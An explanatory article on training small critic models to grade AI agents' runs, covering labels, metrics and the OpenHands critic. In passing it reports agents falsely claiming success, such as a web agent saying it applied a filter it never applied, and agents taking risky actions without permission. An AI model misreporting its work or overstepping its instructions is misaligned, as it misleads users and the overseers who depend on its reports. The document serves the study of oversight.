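# Small trained critics for grading the work of AI agents

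## Agents, trajectories and critics

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running a command or clicking a button, and reading the results. A critic is a model trained to read the record of an agent's work and judge whether it succeeded or where it went wrong. A software test can show whether the work succeeded, if someone has written one, but Hu and Chong (2026) note in *SWE-CRITIX* that realistic tasks often come without such a check, and that a coding agent may interact with its tools hundreds of times. People can read some of these records, but not all of them once agents run by the thousand. Critics are an attempt to make it practical to review every run.

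### A run on a shopping site

An invented example illustrates most of the terms. A person tells a web agent to buy the cheapest desk lamp with a USB port. The agent types "desk lamp USB" into the shop's search box and gets forty results. It sorts them by price, opens the first one, an 18-dollar lamp whose description mentions a USB port, and clicks "Add to cart". The shop shows a cart with one lamp in it and a button marked "Place order". The agent writes that it has bought the lamp and stops without pressing the button, so the order is never placed.

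The full record of such an attempt is a trajectory, or run. For web agents, *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence that starts and ends with an observation of the browser, with the agent's reasoning and action between each observation and the next. In the lamp run, the first observation is the shop's home page and the last is the unpaid cart. A coding agent's trajectory has the same structure, but the actions are shell commands and file edits, and the observations are command output and error messages. When a user keeps making new requests, the record has no natural end, so *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into segments. Each segment begins with a user's request and ends when the agent declares itself finished.

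The lamp run is based on a real mistake. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the language model grading the run wrote that the agent had purchased it.

An outcome label records, as a yes or no, whether the person got what they asked for. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) phrases the question as "would a reasonable user consider the task done?", and for the lamp run the answer is plainly no. A process label grades how well the agent acted along the way. The paper computes this grade from a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. If a rubric gave 3 points for finding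 lamps with a USB port, 3 for choosing the cheapest and 4 for placing the order, the lamp run would earn the first 6 points and score 0.6, with a failed outcome.

The process and outcome labels can differ much more than that. Suppose the shop requires a login to add anything to a cart, and the person never supplied one. Rosset and colleagues would give an agent that found the right lamp full process credit, because it had no way to log in, but would still record the outcome as a failure. If the agent does order the lamp but also buys a two-year warranty the person didn't want, they treat that as a failed outcome too, while the process score loses only some of its points, depending on how serious the side effect is. Lù and colleagues separated these issues differently, by asking experts whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether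 the agent got caught in a loop.

"Process" has different meanings in this literature. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses it for feedback on each step, as opposed to outcome feedback, which depends only on the final state. Rosset and colleagues use it for one number that covers the whole run. Hu and Chong call a grader process-oriented if it examines any of the agent's behaviour along the way. They include their own model, even though its final output is one yes or no and its main training signal is whether the code passed its tests. A critic described as using "process" feedback or grading may therefore have learned mostly from outcomes.

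### Critics and prompted judges

The quickest way to get a grader is to prompt a general language model. This kind of grader, called a prompted judge, receives a trajectory and written instructions but has had no training for grading. A typical prompt, from *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), begins by describing the model as "a binary success predictor for LLM agent trajectories". The model must then output 1 if the agent completed the user's goal correctly and 0 if the agent failed or left the task incomplete. Some prompted judges are far more elaborate. The one that Rosset and colleagues built on GPT-5.2 writes a rubric from the task alone, then matches screenshots to each criterion, scores the evidence and checks separately for side effects. It is still a prompted judge because nobody adjusted the underlying model for grading.

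A critic also starts from an existing language model, but its developers then train it on trajectories whose verdicts they already know. Wang and colleagues use the word in this sense, for a learned evaluator that takes an agent's trace as input and predicts a success value. Other papers call the same thing a verifier, a reward model or a learned judge. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, "critic" has an older and different meaning, a component that estimates how much more reward an agent can expect from its current state. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains both kinds in a single system and calls the one that grades finished runs the "outcome-supervised reward model".

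"Small" refers more to how much computation a critic needs to run than to any fixed size. Developers measure models in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a small critic usually has a few billion of them in use at a time. The critic of Wang and colleagues has 4 billion. In a test on ten segments, it took about 1.1 seconds per segment to fill in a list of 24 behaviours, compared with 17 seconds for the large reasoning model that had labelled its training data. The SWE-Critix model has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Several graders for coding agents have 32 billion parameters and are borderline cases. The savings matter most when grading happens constantly. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), a typical training run for a web agent needed 43,200 calls to a GPT-4.1 judge, which cost about 545 dollars, or a little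 over a cent per verdict. The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic on GPT-4.1's verdicts to replace it.

### Three forms of critic

Some critics output only a score. The usual construction, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, describe it, adds an output to a language model that produces one number between 0 and 1, and trains that number towards 1 on correct work and towards 0 on incorrect work. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and read the score off its next word. The coding critic in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) learned to answer each trajectory with a YES or a NO token. To score a new run, the developers look up the probability that the model assigns to each of the two and divide:

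score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. Qi and colleagues make the same comparison but give a run a 1 if YES is more likely than NO and a 0 otherwise. A score is fast to produce and easy to rank by, but a person can't tell from it what went wrong.

Other critics write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues argue that a score-only verifier makes no use of what language models do best, which is produce text. In their school maths example, two streaming services cost 10 dollars a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and charges 8 dollars for the pair instead of 16. A score-only verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. A verifier trained to check the work line by line found the mistake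 and gave it 0.0015, averaged over many written checks. Zhang and colleagues picked this example, but their reasoning verifiers also did better across their tests than both score-only verifiers and an untrained judge. Part of that advantage came from extra computation, since by default they sampled 32 written checks per solution and averaged the probability of "Yes". The SWE-Critix and OpenWebRL critics also give their reasons before their verdicts.

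It is harder to tell whether reasoning helps as much for agent runs. *SWE-World* (2026) compared graders by letting each choose among eight attempts at the same software bug. Its own 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier raised the share of bugs solved from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two score-only verifiers, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. *SWE-World* attributes its verifier's advantage to the explicit verification steps. The gap of almost nine points is large enough to take seriously, but the score-only verifiers came from other projects and probably differed in training data as well as output format, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

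A critic can also grade each step rather than the finished run. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, give a simple scheme. An action earns 1 if it completes the task, zero or more if it makes progress, and a negative value if it contributes nothing. In the lamp run, the search, the sorting, the choice of product and the click on "Add to cart" would all count as progress, and only the closing announcement would get a negative grade. A single grade for the whole run would show only that it failed. *Web-Shepherd* (2025), a small critic with 8 billion parameters, grades a web agent's steps against a checklist for the task. Grading steps takes more compute, since the critic must run once per step instead of once per run, but the grades arrive while the agent can still change course.

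These forms overlap, since a critic of single steps or of whole runs may either output only scores or write reasons. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists outcome, process and generative verifiers as though they were alternatives. Hu and Chong's grid seems better. One axis shows what the grader examines, and the other shows whether it is trained and whether it returns a number or prose.

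In 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to output the probability that a solution to a school maths problem was correct. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. The training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct. Researchers applied the idea to agents in 2024. Pan and colleagues prompted general models to grade web and phone runs. Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter critic that was right about 80% of the time on web runs, compared with 71 to 73% for judges based on GPT-4. The SWE-Gym project trained a critic for coding agents.

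### Measuring a critic's agreement with a reference

Researchers train or test a critic against a reference judgement, so a critic that is right 80% of the time agrees with that judgement in 80% of cases. The judgement may come from software tests, rules, experts, users or a stronger model. For SWE-Critix, it is whether the agent's code passed the tests for the bug. Hu and Chong trained their critic in two stages and tested it on 43,445 runs, on software issues that they had kept out of training. Of these runs, 28,741 had succeeded and 14,704 had failed.

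The final critic correctly classified 24,499 successful runs and 9,426 failed runs. It misclassified 5,278 failed runs as successful (false positives) and 4,242 successful runs as failed (false alarms). Hu and Chong publish accuracy, precision, recall and F1; balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa (κ) can be calculated from their counts. For comparison, the table includes a baseline that labels every run successful.

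| | Always "success" | SWE-Critix, after first training stage | SWE-Critix, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes recognised | 28,741 | 19,340 | 24,499 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,401 | 4,242 |
| Failures recognised | 0 | 9,181 | 9,426 |
| False positives | 14,704 | 5,523 | 5,278 |
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| Precision | 66.2% | 77.8% | 82.3% |
| Recall | 100% | 67.3% | 85.2% |
| F1 | 79.6% | 72.2% | 83.7% |
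| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 64.9% | 74.7% |
| κ | 0 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference, which here is (24,499 + 9,426) / 43,445, or 78%. Papers quote this figure most readily, but it needs the most care because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. Two thirds of these runs were successes, so the constant answer of "success" scores 66%. The half-trained critic in the middle column scores slightly lower, although it recognised more than 9,000 failures and the constant answer recognised none.

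The untrained base model is a more extreme case. Given the same runs and a prompt, it recognised 51 of the 14,704 failures. Hu and Chong report accuracy of 57% for this model and 78% after training, a gain of 21 points. However, they count unreadable answers as errors, and they could extract a verdict from only 37,159 of the base model's 43,445 answers. Among those, it was right 66% of the time, the same as always answering "success". Some of the 21 points therefore come from learning to give a readable answer. Measured against always answering "success", the gain from learning to grade is closer to 12 points.

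Accuracy combines two kinds of error, which precision and recall measure separately. Precision is the share of runs the critic calls successful that really were, which for SWE-Critix is 24,499 out of 29,777, or 82%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the critic recognised, here 24,499 out of 28,741, or 85%. Which matters more depends on the use. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision, because someone who collects "successful" runs to train the next agent would otherwise be training it on mistakes. Someone who wants to catch bad work will care more about recall on the failures, where SWE-Critix is weaker and recognised only 64%. Papers also differ on which class they call positive. If failure is the positive class, the same critic has a precision of 69% and a recall of 64%, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which class is positive.

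F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. It ignores correctly recognised failures, which makes it misleading when most runs succeed. On these data, answering "success" for every run gives an F1 of 80%, higher than the half-trained critic's 72%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for class imbalance by averaging the recall on successes and the recall on failures. The final critic's recall is 85.2% on successes and 64.1% on failures, so its balanced accuracy is 74.7%. A critic that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, whatever the proportion of successes in the data.

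κ takes another route and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The final critic calls 68.5% of runs successful, and 66.2% of them are. If its verdicts had nothing to do with the runs, the critic and the tests would both land on "success" in 45.3% of cases (0.685 × 0.662) and both on "failure" in 10.6% (0.315 × 0.338), which makes 56.0% agreement by luck. Then

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.781 − 0.560) / (1 − 0.560) ≈ 0.50

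The critic's level of agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. That is much less impressive than "78% accurate" sounds, but it is the figure to compare with measures of how well two people agree with each other.

Even κ changes with the proportion of successful runs. Suppose SWE-Critix still recognized 85% of successes and 64% of failures but graded an agent that succeeds only 15% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would stay the same, but its accuracy would drop to 67%, its κ to 0.28 and its precision to 30%, so seven in ten of the runs it approved would be failures. The web agent that Pan and colleagues graded in 2024 had roughly this success rate. Their three stronger evaluator designs agreed with the benchmark's own checks on 74 to 82% of runs, while labeling every run a failure would have scored about 84%. The proportion of successes can also vary within a single test set.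 On one of the three task collections in the SWE-Critix test, the final critic was right on 62% of runs, with a κ of about 0.18, while labeling every run a success would have been right on 68%.

All of these measures require yes-or-no verdicts. A critic that outputs a score therefore needs a threshold, and a poor threshold can make a good critic look bad. AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three successful runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed runs score 0.6 and 0.2. The successful run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Scores assigned without regard to the runs give an AUC of 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a critic that gave every success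 0.99 and every failure 0.98 would have a perfect AUC, though its scores would be useless as probabilities. How well scores match actual probabilities is a separate property, called calibration.

Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason to ask for AUC alongside F1. They tested several critics on real coding sessions, using a reference based on how much of the agent's code survived into the final version. A critic trained only on benchmark runs scored an F1 of 0.70, and their best critic, which was also trained on real sessions, scored 0.71. But the benchmark-only critic reached 0.70 by labeling nearly every session a success, and its AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The best critic had an AUC of 0.69.

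## Reference judgements used as labels

A critic learns to reproduce its labels, including their mistakes. Suppose a developer labels web runs with a rule that accepts the answer "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence containing those words. With enough of these labels, a critic will learn to treat full sentences as a sign of failure. Random mistakes do less harm because they have no pattern for the critic to learn, and they average out with more data. The usual accuracy test won't reveal systematic mistakes, because it compares the critic with the same reference that produced them.

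### Unit tests

For coding agents, the reference is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with an expected one. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a reported issue and a copy of the code, and the agent returns a patch, a set of edits. The tests come from the project's history. Some fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, and others check behaviour that the fix should not change. A patch that passes therefore gives the expected results only on the tested inputs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call such a patch plausible and treat correctness as a broader claim about everything the software should do.

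Once the tests exist, producing a label takes only computing time. But some of those labels can be wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses the term "weak specification" for tests that check too little and accept wrong patches, and "solution bias" for tests that reject a correct patch because it differs from the developers' own.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a weak test. In a task from the web framework Django, the software passes a database password to another program that accepts only strings, so the developers' fix converts the password to a string first. The original test used only a password that was already a string, so 25 agent patches without the conversion passed. All 25 failed once the test included passwords that weren't strings.

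The measured rate of wrong patches that pass depends on how thoroughly someone checks them. *UTBoost* (2025) used extra tests to find faults in 92 of 584 passing patches, all from 26 tasks whose existing tests it had already found insufficient. Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on a much broader set of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. They then tested more aggressively by having a language model write tests for code that the existing tests didn't run. Next, they had the model write wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. Wu and colleagues also review PatchDiff, an audit that ran all of a project's developer tests instead of the benchmark's selection.

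| Added check on SWE-bench Verified | Patches that had passed | Rejected by the added check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* tests | 11,041 | 105 | 1.0% |
| All developer tests (PatchDiff) | 877 | 68 | 7.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, leaving out 53 tasks with faulty new tests | 11,041 | 1,683 | 15.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, with those tests corrected | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |

Stronger tests bring errors of their own. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where a new test required a detail peculiar to the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. The best current estimate seems to be that 15 to 20% of accepted patches are wrong, though some cases have no clear answer. PatchDiff found 260 patches that behaved differently from the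 developers' fix on some input. Wu and colleagues report that its reviewers examined 77 of these, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

Some of the false alarms counted against SWE-Critix could well be correct verdicts. Hu and Chong's evaluation included 28,741 runs that had passed their tests. If 20% of those were wrong, that would be about 5,700 runs, more than the critic's 4,242 false alarms. The 20% rate comes from different agents, though, and may not apply to these runs.

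Newer, harder tasks still have this problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Human reviewers, five engineers per task, judged low-coverage tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while a pipeline of AI investigators put the figure at 4.1%. The reviewers marked 34.1% of tasks as broken overall. In most of these, the main fault was instead overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, all of which can fail an agent that did reasonable work.

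When a project has no suitable tests, a developer can have a model write them, but the labels get worse. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which 50 of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o, passed model-written tests but failed the withheld official ones. They also report that the best setup in *SWEPatchTest* produced tests that distinguished the original code from the developers' fix on 59% of tasks. The tests did that and also sorted every sampled patch correctly on only 9% of tasks.

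Even a perfect test would miss things that matter to maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 agent patches without knowing who or what had written them. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were just badly written. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

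### Rule-based checks and AgentRewardBench

For web and desktop agents, developers usually write a rule for each task that checks the end result, such as the agent's answer, the address of the last page, or a record in a database. Running a rule takes little compute, but an expert has to spend time writing each one.

AgentRewardBench is still the main test of how well such rules match human judgement. Lù and colleagues took 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, ranging from shopping and forum posts to IT administration. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, leaving out the text-only Llama where tasks needed images. Six researchers who specialise in web agents read the screenshots, actions and reasoning. They answered the three questions about success, side effects and repetition for each trajectory, which gave 3,906 yes-or-no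 labels, and settled unclear cases by discussion.

Measured against the experts' judgements, the benchmarks' official rules had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. Lù and colleagues also tested 12 prompted judges, and none exceeded 70% precision. Readers can use the paper's published percentages to recover the counts for the 1,106 runs in the test portion. The experts judged 295 of those runs successful.

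| | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs accepted as successful | 197 | 351 |
| Correctly accepted | 165 | 245 |
| Failures wrongly accepted | 32 | 106 |
| Successes missed | 130 | 50 |
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |

The rules and the judge have similar accuracy, about 85% (162 errors) and 86% (156 errors), but they make different kinds of error. If used to train a critic, the rules' labels would include many good runs marked as failures, while the judge's would include many failures marked as good.

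The Acadia answer is a real case from Lù and colleagues, in which an agent named the right park in a sentence about Portland, Maine, but the rule accepted only the name. Such errors affect some agents more than others. Across all five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under the rules (19.5% against 16.3%) but a lower one according to the experts (22.3% against 31.3%). A critic trained on the rules' judgements could learn the same bias.

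Two later audits also found good runs among the recorded failures. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 16 to be successes that the rule had missed and 7 to be impossible tasks, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. This agrees quite well with the rules' 55.9% recall in AgentRewardBench, where 130 of the 909 test runs that the rules rejected, or 14%, were successes. Some agreement is expected, because 93 of the 150 runs came from AgentRewardBench.

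In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) used a newer agent, based on GPT-5.5, and 165 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites. Across four settings, the rules accepted 192 runs, and human reviewers found another 47 successes among the rejected runs. The rules missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the true successes, depending on the setting. That is better than the rules did in AgentRewardBench, but it may understate the misses, because reviewers changed a verdict only when the evidence clearly showed the task was complete. Neither audit checked the runs that the rules accepted, so neither measured the false positive rate.

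Rules can also be too generous. Many WebArena tasks only require the answer to contain a certain string, so an agent can pass by including the right item among wrong ones. *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced this matching with a vote among five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected the wrong reference labels on 71 tasks.

Checks of database records seem to do better, at least on short tasks. In WorkArena, where agents do basic jobs on a business platform, the rules recognised 34 of the 37 successes in Lù and colleagues' test data and accepted no failures. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena failures. But on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same platform, the rules missed 32 of 52 successes.

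### Expert annotation

Expert labels are the usual standard for checking other labels because an expert can read the whole run and judge whether it did what the user wanted. They are also the most expensive. Rosset and colleagues labelled two sets of runs, one of 140 and one of 106, and say they kept both small because of the cost. Most runs in AgentRewardBench have only one expert's label. A second annotator also labelled one agent's runs on one benchmark, and the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases.

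Experts disagree more when the question is harder. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch independently, and all five agreed on 118 patches (62%). METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Much of that disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, since the maintainers rated these patches on average about 90% of the way to being ready.

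Some expert errors lean towards marking failed runs as successful, since a failure may show up in only one screenshot out of dozens. Rosset and colleagues found that annotators who changed their verdict after reading an automatic report nearly always moved from success to failure. They also rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and judged 8 to be failures. The sample is small, and they applied their own guidelines, so the disagreement may reflect a different definition of success as much as carelessness. A critic trained on either set of labels would learn the definition behind those labels.

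### Traces left by users

Developers who run a coding agent as a product can also use evidence of what users thought of its work without having to ask them. Programmers normally submit changes to a shared project as a pull request, a bundle of edits for others to review, which is merged if the maintainers accept it. Wang and colleagues label every segment of work linked to a pull request by whether it was merged.

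Merge is a blunt label. Several conversations may feed into one pull request, and a user may throw out the agent's code and write a replacement before merging. Code survival is a finer measure, calculated for each segment:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged change / all lines those commits added or modified

A commit is a saved set of edits. Suppose a user asks for a feature that exports data to a spreadsheet, and the agent makes two commits, one of 80 lines and one of 40. The user then asks for a different date format, and the agent commits another 30 lines. When the project merges the pull request, 60 of the first 80 lines remain, 12 of the next 40, and all of the last 30. The first segment's survival is (60 + 12) / (80 + 40) = 0.6, and the second's is 30 / 30 = 1. Under the merge label, both count as full successes. If the survival label must be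 yes or no, the developer has to choose a threshold. The first segment counts as a success if the threshold is half the lines, but not if it is all of them.

To calculate survival, Wang and colleagues first search the agent's tool output for proof that the agent created a particular commit, and leave the segment unlabelled if the evidence is ambiguous. They then compare lines by file, type of change and text. The labels need no annotators, but of 151,837 segments, only 4% had a survival label and 6% a merge label. A segment in which the agent only explained some code has no commits, so it can't have a survival score.

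Whether code survives also depends on things other than its quality. Users sometimes delete good code because they changed their minds, or keep bad code because nobody noticed the fault. Wang and colleagues train their best critic on survival, but they treat it as a signal to learn from and not as proof that the code is correct.

In their data, SWE-bench runs with an incomplete implementation passed the tests 21 percentage points less often than other runs, but in real sessions the same flaw made almost no difference to the user-based label. Segments in which the agent took risky actions without permission scored 5 points higher on that label than the rest, and those in which it added unrequested features scored 4 points higher. These are correlations, and the kind of work or user may explain them. Still, such labels alone would not train a critic to mark down an agent for overstepping its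 instructions.

### Annotation by a stronger model

A developer can also ask a larger model for the labels, as the OpenWebRL project did with GPT-4.1. This is quicker than hiring experts and works on any run. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to label the 24 behaviours that their critic learned to predict, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the user. They sent the requests in batches because labelling one segment at a time would have taken about a month. They hid the merge and survival results from o3 so that its labels would describe the agent's behaviour rather than the outcome. They did not have people verify the labels, so the critic's reported average AUC of 0.78 on these behaviours measures how well it matches o3's labels.

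The mistakes a critic copies from a judge may include accepting an agent's false claims. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A critic trained on that verdict would learn to accept confident closing messages. Judges did worse still on side effects. The GPT-4o judge caught 92% of the runs that experts had flagged for side effects, but more than nine in ten of its own flags were wrong.

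Those judges date from early 2025, and better ones now exist. Rosset and colleagues' GPT-5.2 verifier wrongly passed only 1% of the failed runs in one of their sets and 8% in the other, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs. Judgements from stronger models still need a human check. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet the same 150 runs and the same written instructions, the two models differed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 runs.

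### Hard cases of success

Some labels disagree because people define success differently, not because anyone made an error. For example, Rosset and colleagues fail the agent on outcome but not on process when it can't buy the lamp without a login. Dong and colleagues put runs that the environment made impossible to complete in a separate category, "broken task", and don't count them against the agent. In one such run, one search engine returned an error and the next demanded a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots). A plain outcome label is right for a critic that tells the user whether the lamp is coming, but in a comparison of agents it would unfairly lower the score of an agent that met an obstacle it couldn't control.

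A rule that checks only whether the lamp is in the order would pass the purchase with an unrequested warranty. Rosset and colleagues also fail this purchase on outcome, while Lù and colleagues' experts could mark it as a success with a side effect. Both groups' schemes record the problem, but a developer who trains a critic only on the success answers from Lù and colleagues would teach it to overlook the warranty. Smaller departures from the request are harder to judge. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who wants a restaurant table will usually accept a different booking site, and that most people will forgive rounding 5.95 dollars to 6.

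An agent may also find a valid answer that the rule's author never considered. Lù and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site. If the rule accepts only one listing and the agent finds another that fits the request just as well, the rule wrongly rejects it. A person comparing the listing with the request would see the mistake. The usual remedy is to loosen the rule, but a looser rule may accept listings that don't fit.

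The Django password patch is harder to catch. It passes the original tests, so its test-based label is "success". If the project merges it and nobody changes the code before survival is measured, its merge and survival labels are also "success". An expert or a stronger model might reject it, but only if they think of a password that isn't a string.

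## Training critics that grade a whole run

Critics can be trained on benchmark runs, which all have test results but only partly resemble everyday programming, or on sessions from a working product, which are everyday programming but very few of which have an outcome label. Wang and colleagues trained a critic mainly on product sessions, so they had to find a way to use runs with no recorded outcome. Hu and Chong had more than 200,000 runs with test results and concentrated on a model that writes out its reasons.

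### The OpenHands critic

The developers of OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, released a critic with 32 billion parameters in April 2025. In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, they argued that a critic trained on enough data could generalise to many kinds of software work. Wang and colleagues pursued the idea with a model an eighth of that size and data from real users.

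Wang and colleagues start with a log of calls to the agent's language model, in which each entry has a time stamp, the input text and the output text. They sort the entries by time and start a new episode when the agent's set of tools changes or when the earlier messages stop matching those of the previous call. Such a mismatch happens when the software condenses a long conversation. Within an episode, they end a segment when the agent calls its "finish" tool. The 38,241 conversations yielded 151,837 segments, about four each.

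Code survival labels cover 4% of segments overall, but just under 3% of the training segments (4,266 of 150,290), because Wang and colleagues reserved about a fifth of the labels for testing.

A few thousand yes-or-no labels are probably too few to train a critic that grades whole runs. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained coding critics on 500 to 100,000 runs and had each pick the best of several attempts. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes made worse picks when they had more attempts to choose from, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a failed run with a mistakenly high score.

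Wang and colleagues gave the critic more to learn from each segment. They had o3 and Claude Opus 4 look for behaviours that distinguished good sessions from bad ones, and domain experts merged, split and reworded the suggestions until the list settled at 24 items. Thirteen describe the agent's conduct, such as skipping tests or adding features nobody asked for. Nine concern the user's reply, including its overall sentiment and whether the user asks to undo the work. The other two separate failures of the surrounding system, such as a network outage, from failures the agent caused, such as filling the disk with its own logs.

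o3 then labelled every segment. Its instructions define the items quite narrowly: a loop, for instance, means repeating the same failed action at least three times. A reply like "Use DESC not ASC" counts as a correction, because the agent had the right goal and got a detail wrong, while "That's not what I meant" counts as a clarification. o3 had to cite evidence for each behaviour it marked and to answer "false" when unsure. It could also read the user's next message, if there was one. The critic's input ends when the agent finishes, so for the nine reply items it has to predict how the user will react.

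### The joint loss

The critic starts from Qwen3-4B, a general language model. Such a model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes the standard score-only design, in which developers replace this layer with a linear one that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Wang and colleagues' critic produces several numbers instead. According to its model card from OpenHands, the released model has 26 outputs, one for success and 25 for rubric features, although the paper counts 24 features. Training adjusts all 4 billion parameters as well as the new layer.

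The training loss is binary cross-entropy. For a label y, which is 1 or 0, and a predicted probability p, it is

BCE(y, p) = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If the critic gives a segment a 0.8 chance of success and the segment succeeds, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the segment fails, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The loss grows quickly as the critic becomes more confident in a wrong prediction.

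Wang and colleagues combine success and behaviours in one objective. In its simplest form, with equal weight on every term, the loss for one segment is

loss = m · BCE(s, p) + Σₖ aₖ · BCE(rₖ, qₖ)

Here s is the success label and p is the critic's predicted probability of success. For each behaviour k, rₖ is o3's label and qₖ is the critic's prediction. m is 1 if the segment has a success label and 0 if it doesn't. aₖ does the same for the label on behaviour k, because the items about the user's reply don't apply when the user never replied.

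Suppose a user asks the agent to explain a function in three bullet points, and the agent writes a page of prose. There is no commit, so there is no survival label, m is 0, and the success term drops out of the loss. But o3 has marked the agent as ignoring an instruction. If the critic gave that behaviour a probability of 0.3, the behaviour's term adds −ln 0.3, or 1.20, to the loss, and training pushes the prediction up. The critic can therefore learn from the 96% of segments that have no survival label. Because all the outputs draw on the same internal layers, this training may also improve its estimates of success.

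Survival is a fraction, so it must be converted before it can serve as s. Wang and colleagues tried three versions. The strict version sets s to 1 only if every line survives, and the lenient version does so if at least half survive. In the third, the critic learns to predict the fraction itself, and the success term uses squared error instead of cross-entropy.

Length is a practical problem for any critic that reads whole runs. The average real segment has 38,000 tokens, and one in ten has more than 69,000, but the critic was trained with a window of 64,000. Wang and colleagues cut the start of longer segments to keep the most recent events. The user's request comes at the start, so the critic may have to judge some of the longest runs without seeing it. The released model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, four times its training window.

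### What the labels and rubrics contributed

Wang and colleagues tested each critic on held-out real sessions, with the same kind of label used to train it, and on SWE-bench runs by agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All the critics below were trained on real sessions.

| Training targets | Success label | AUC, real sessions | AUC, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | Merge | 0.64 | 0.64 |
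| Success and rubrics | Merge | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Success only | Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Success and rubrics | Survival, every line | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Success and rubrics | Survival, at least half | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Success and rubrics | Survival, raw score | 0.51 | 0.62 |

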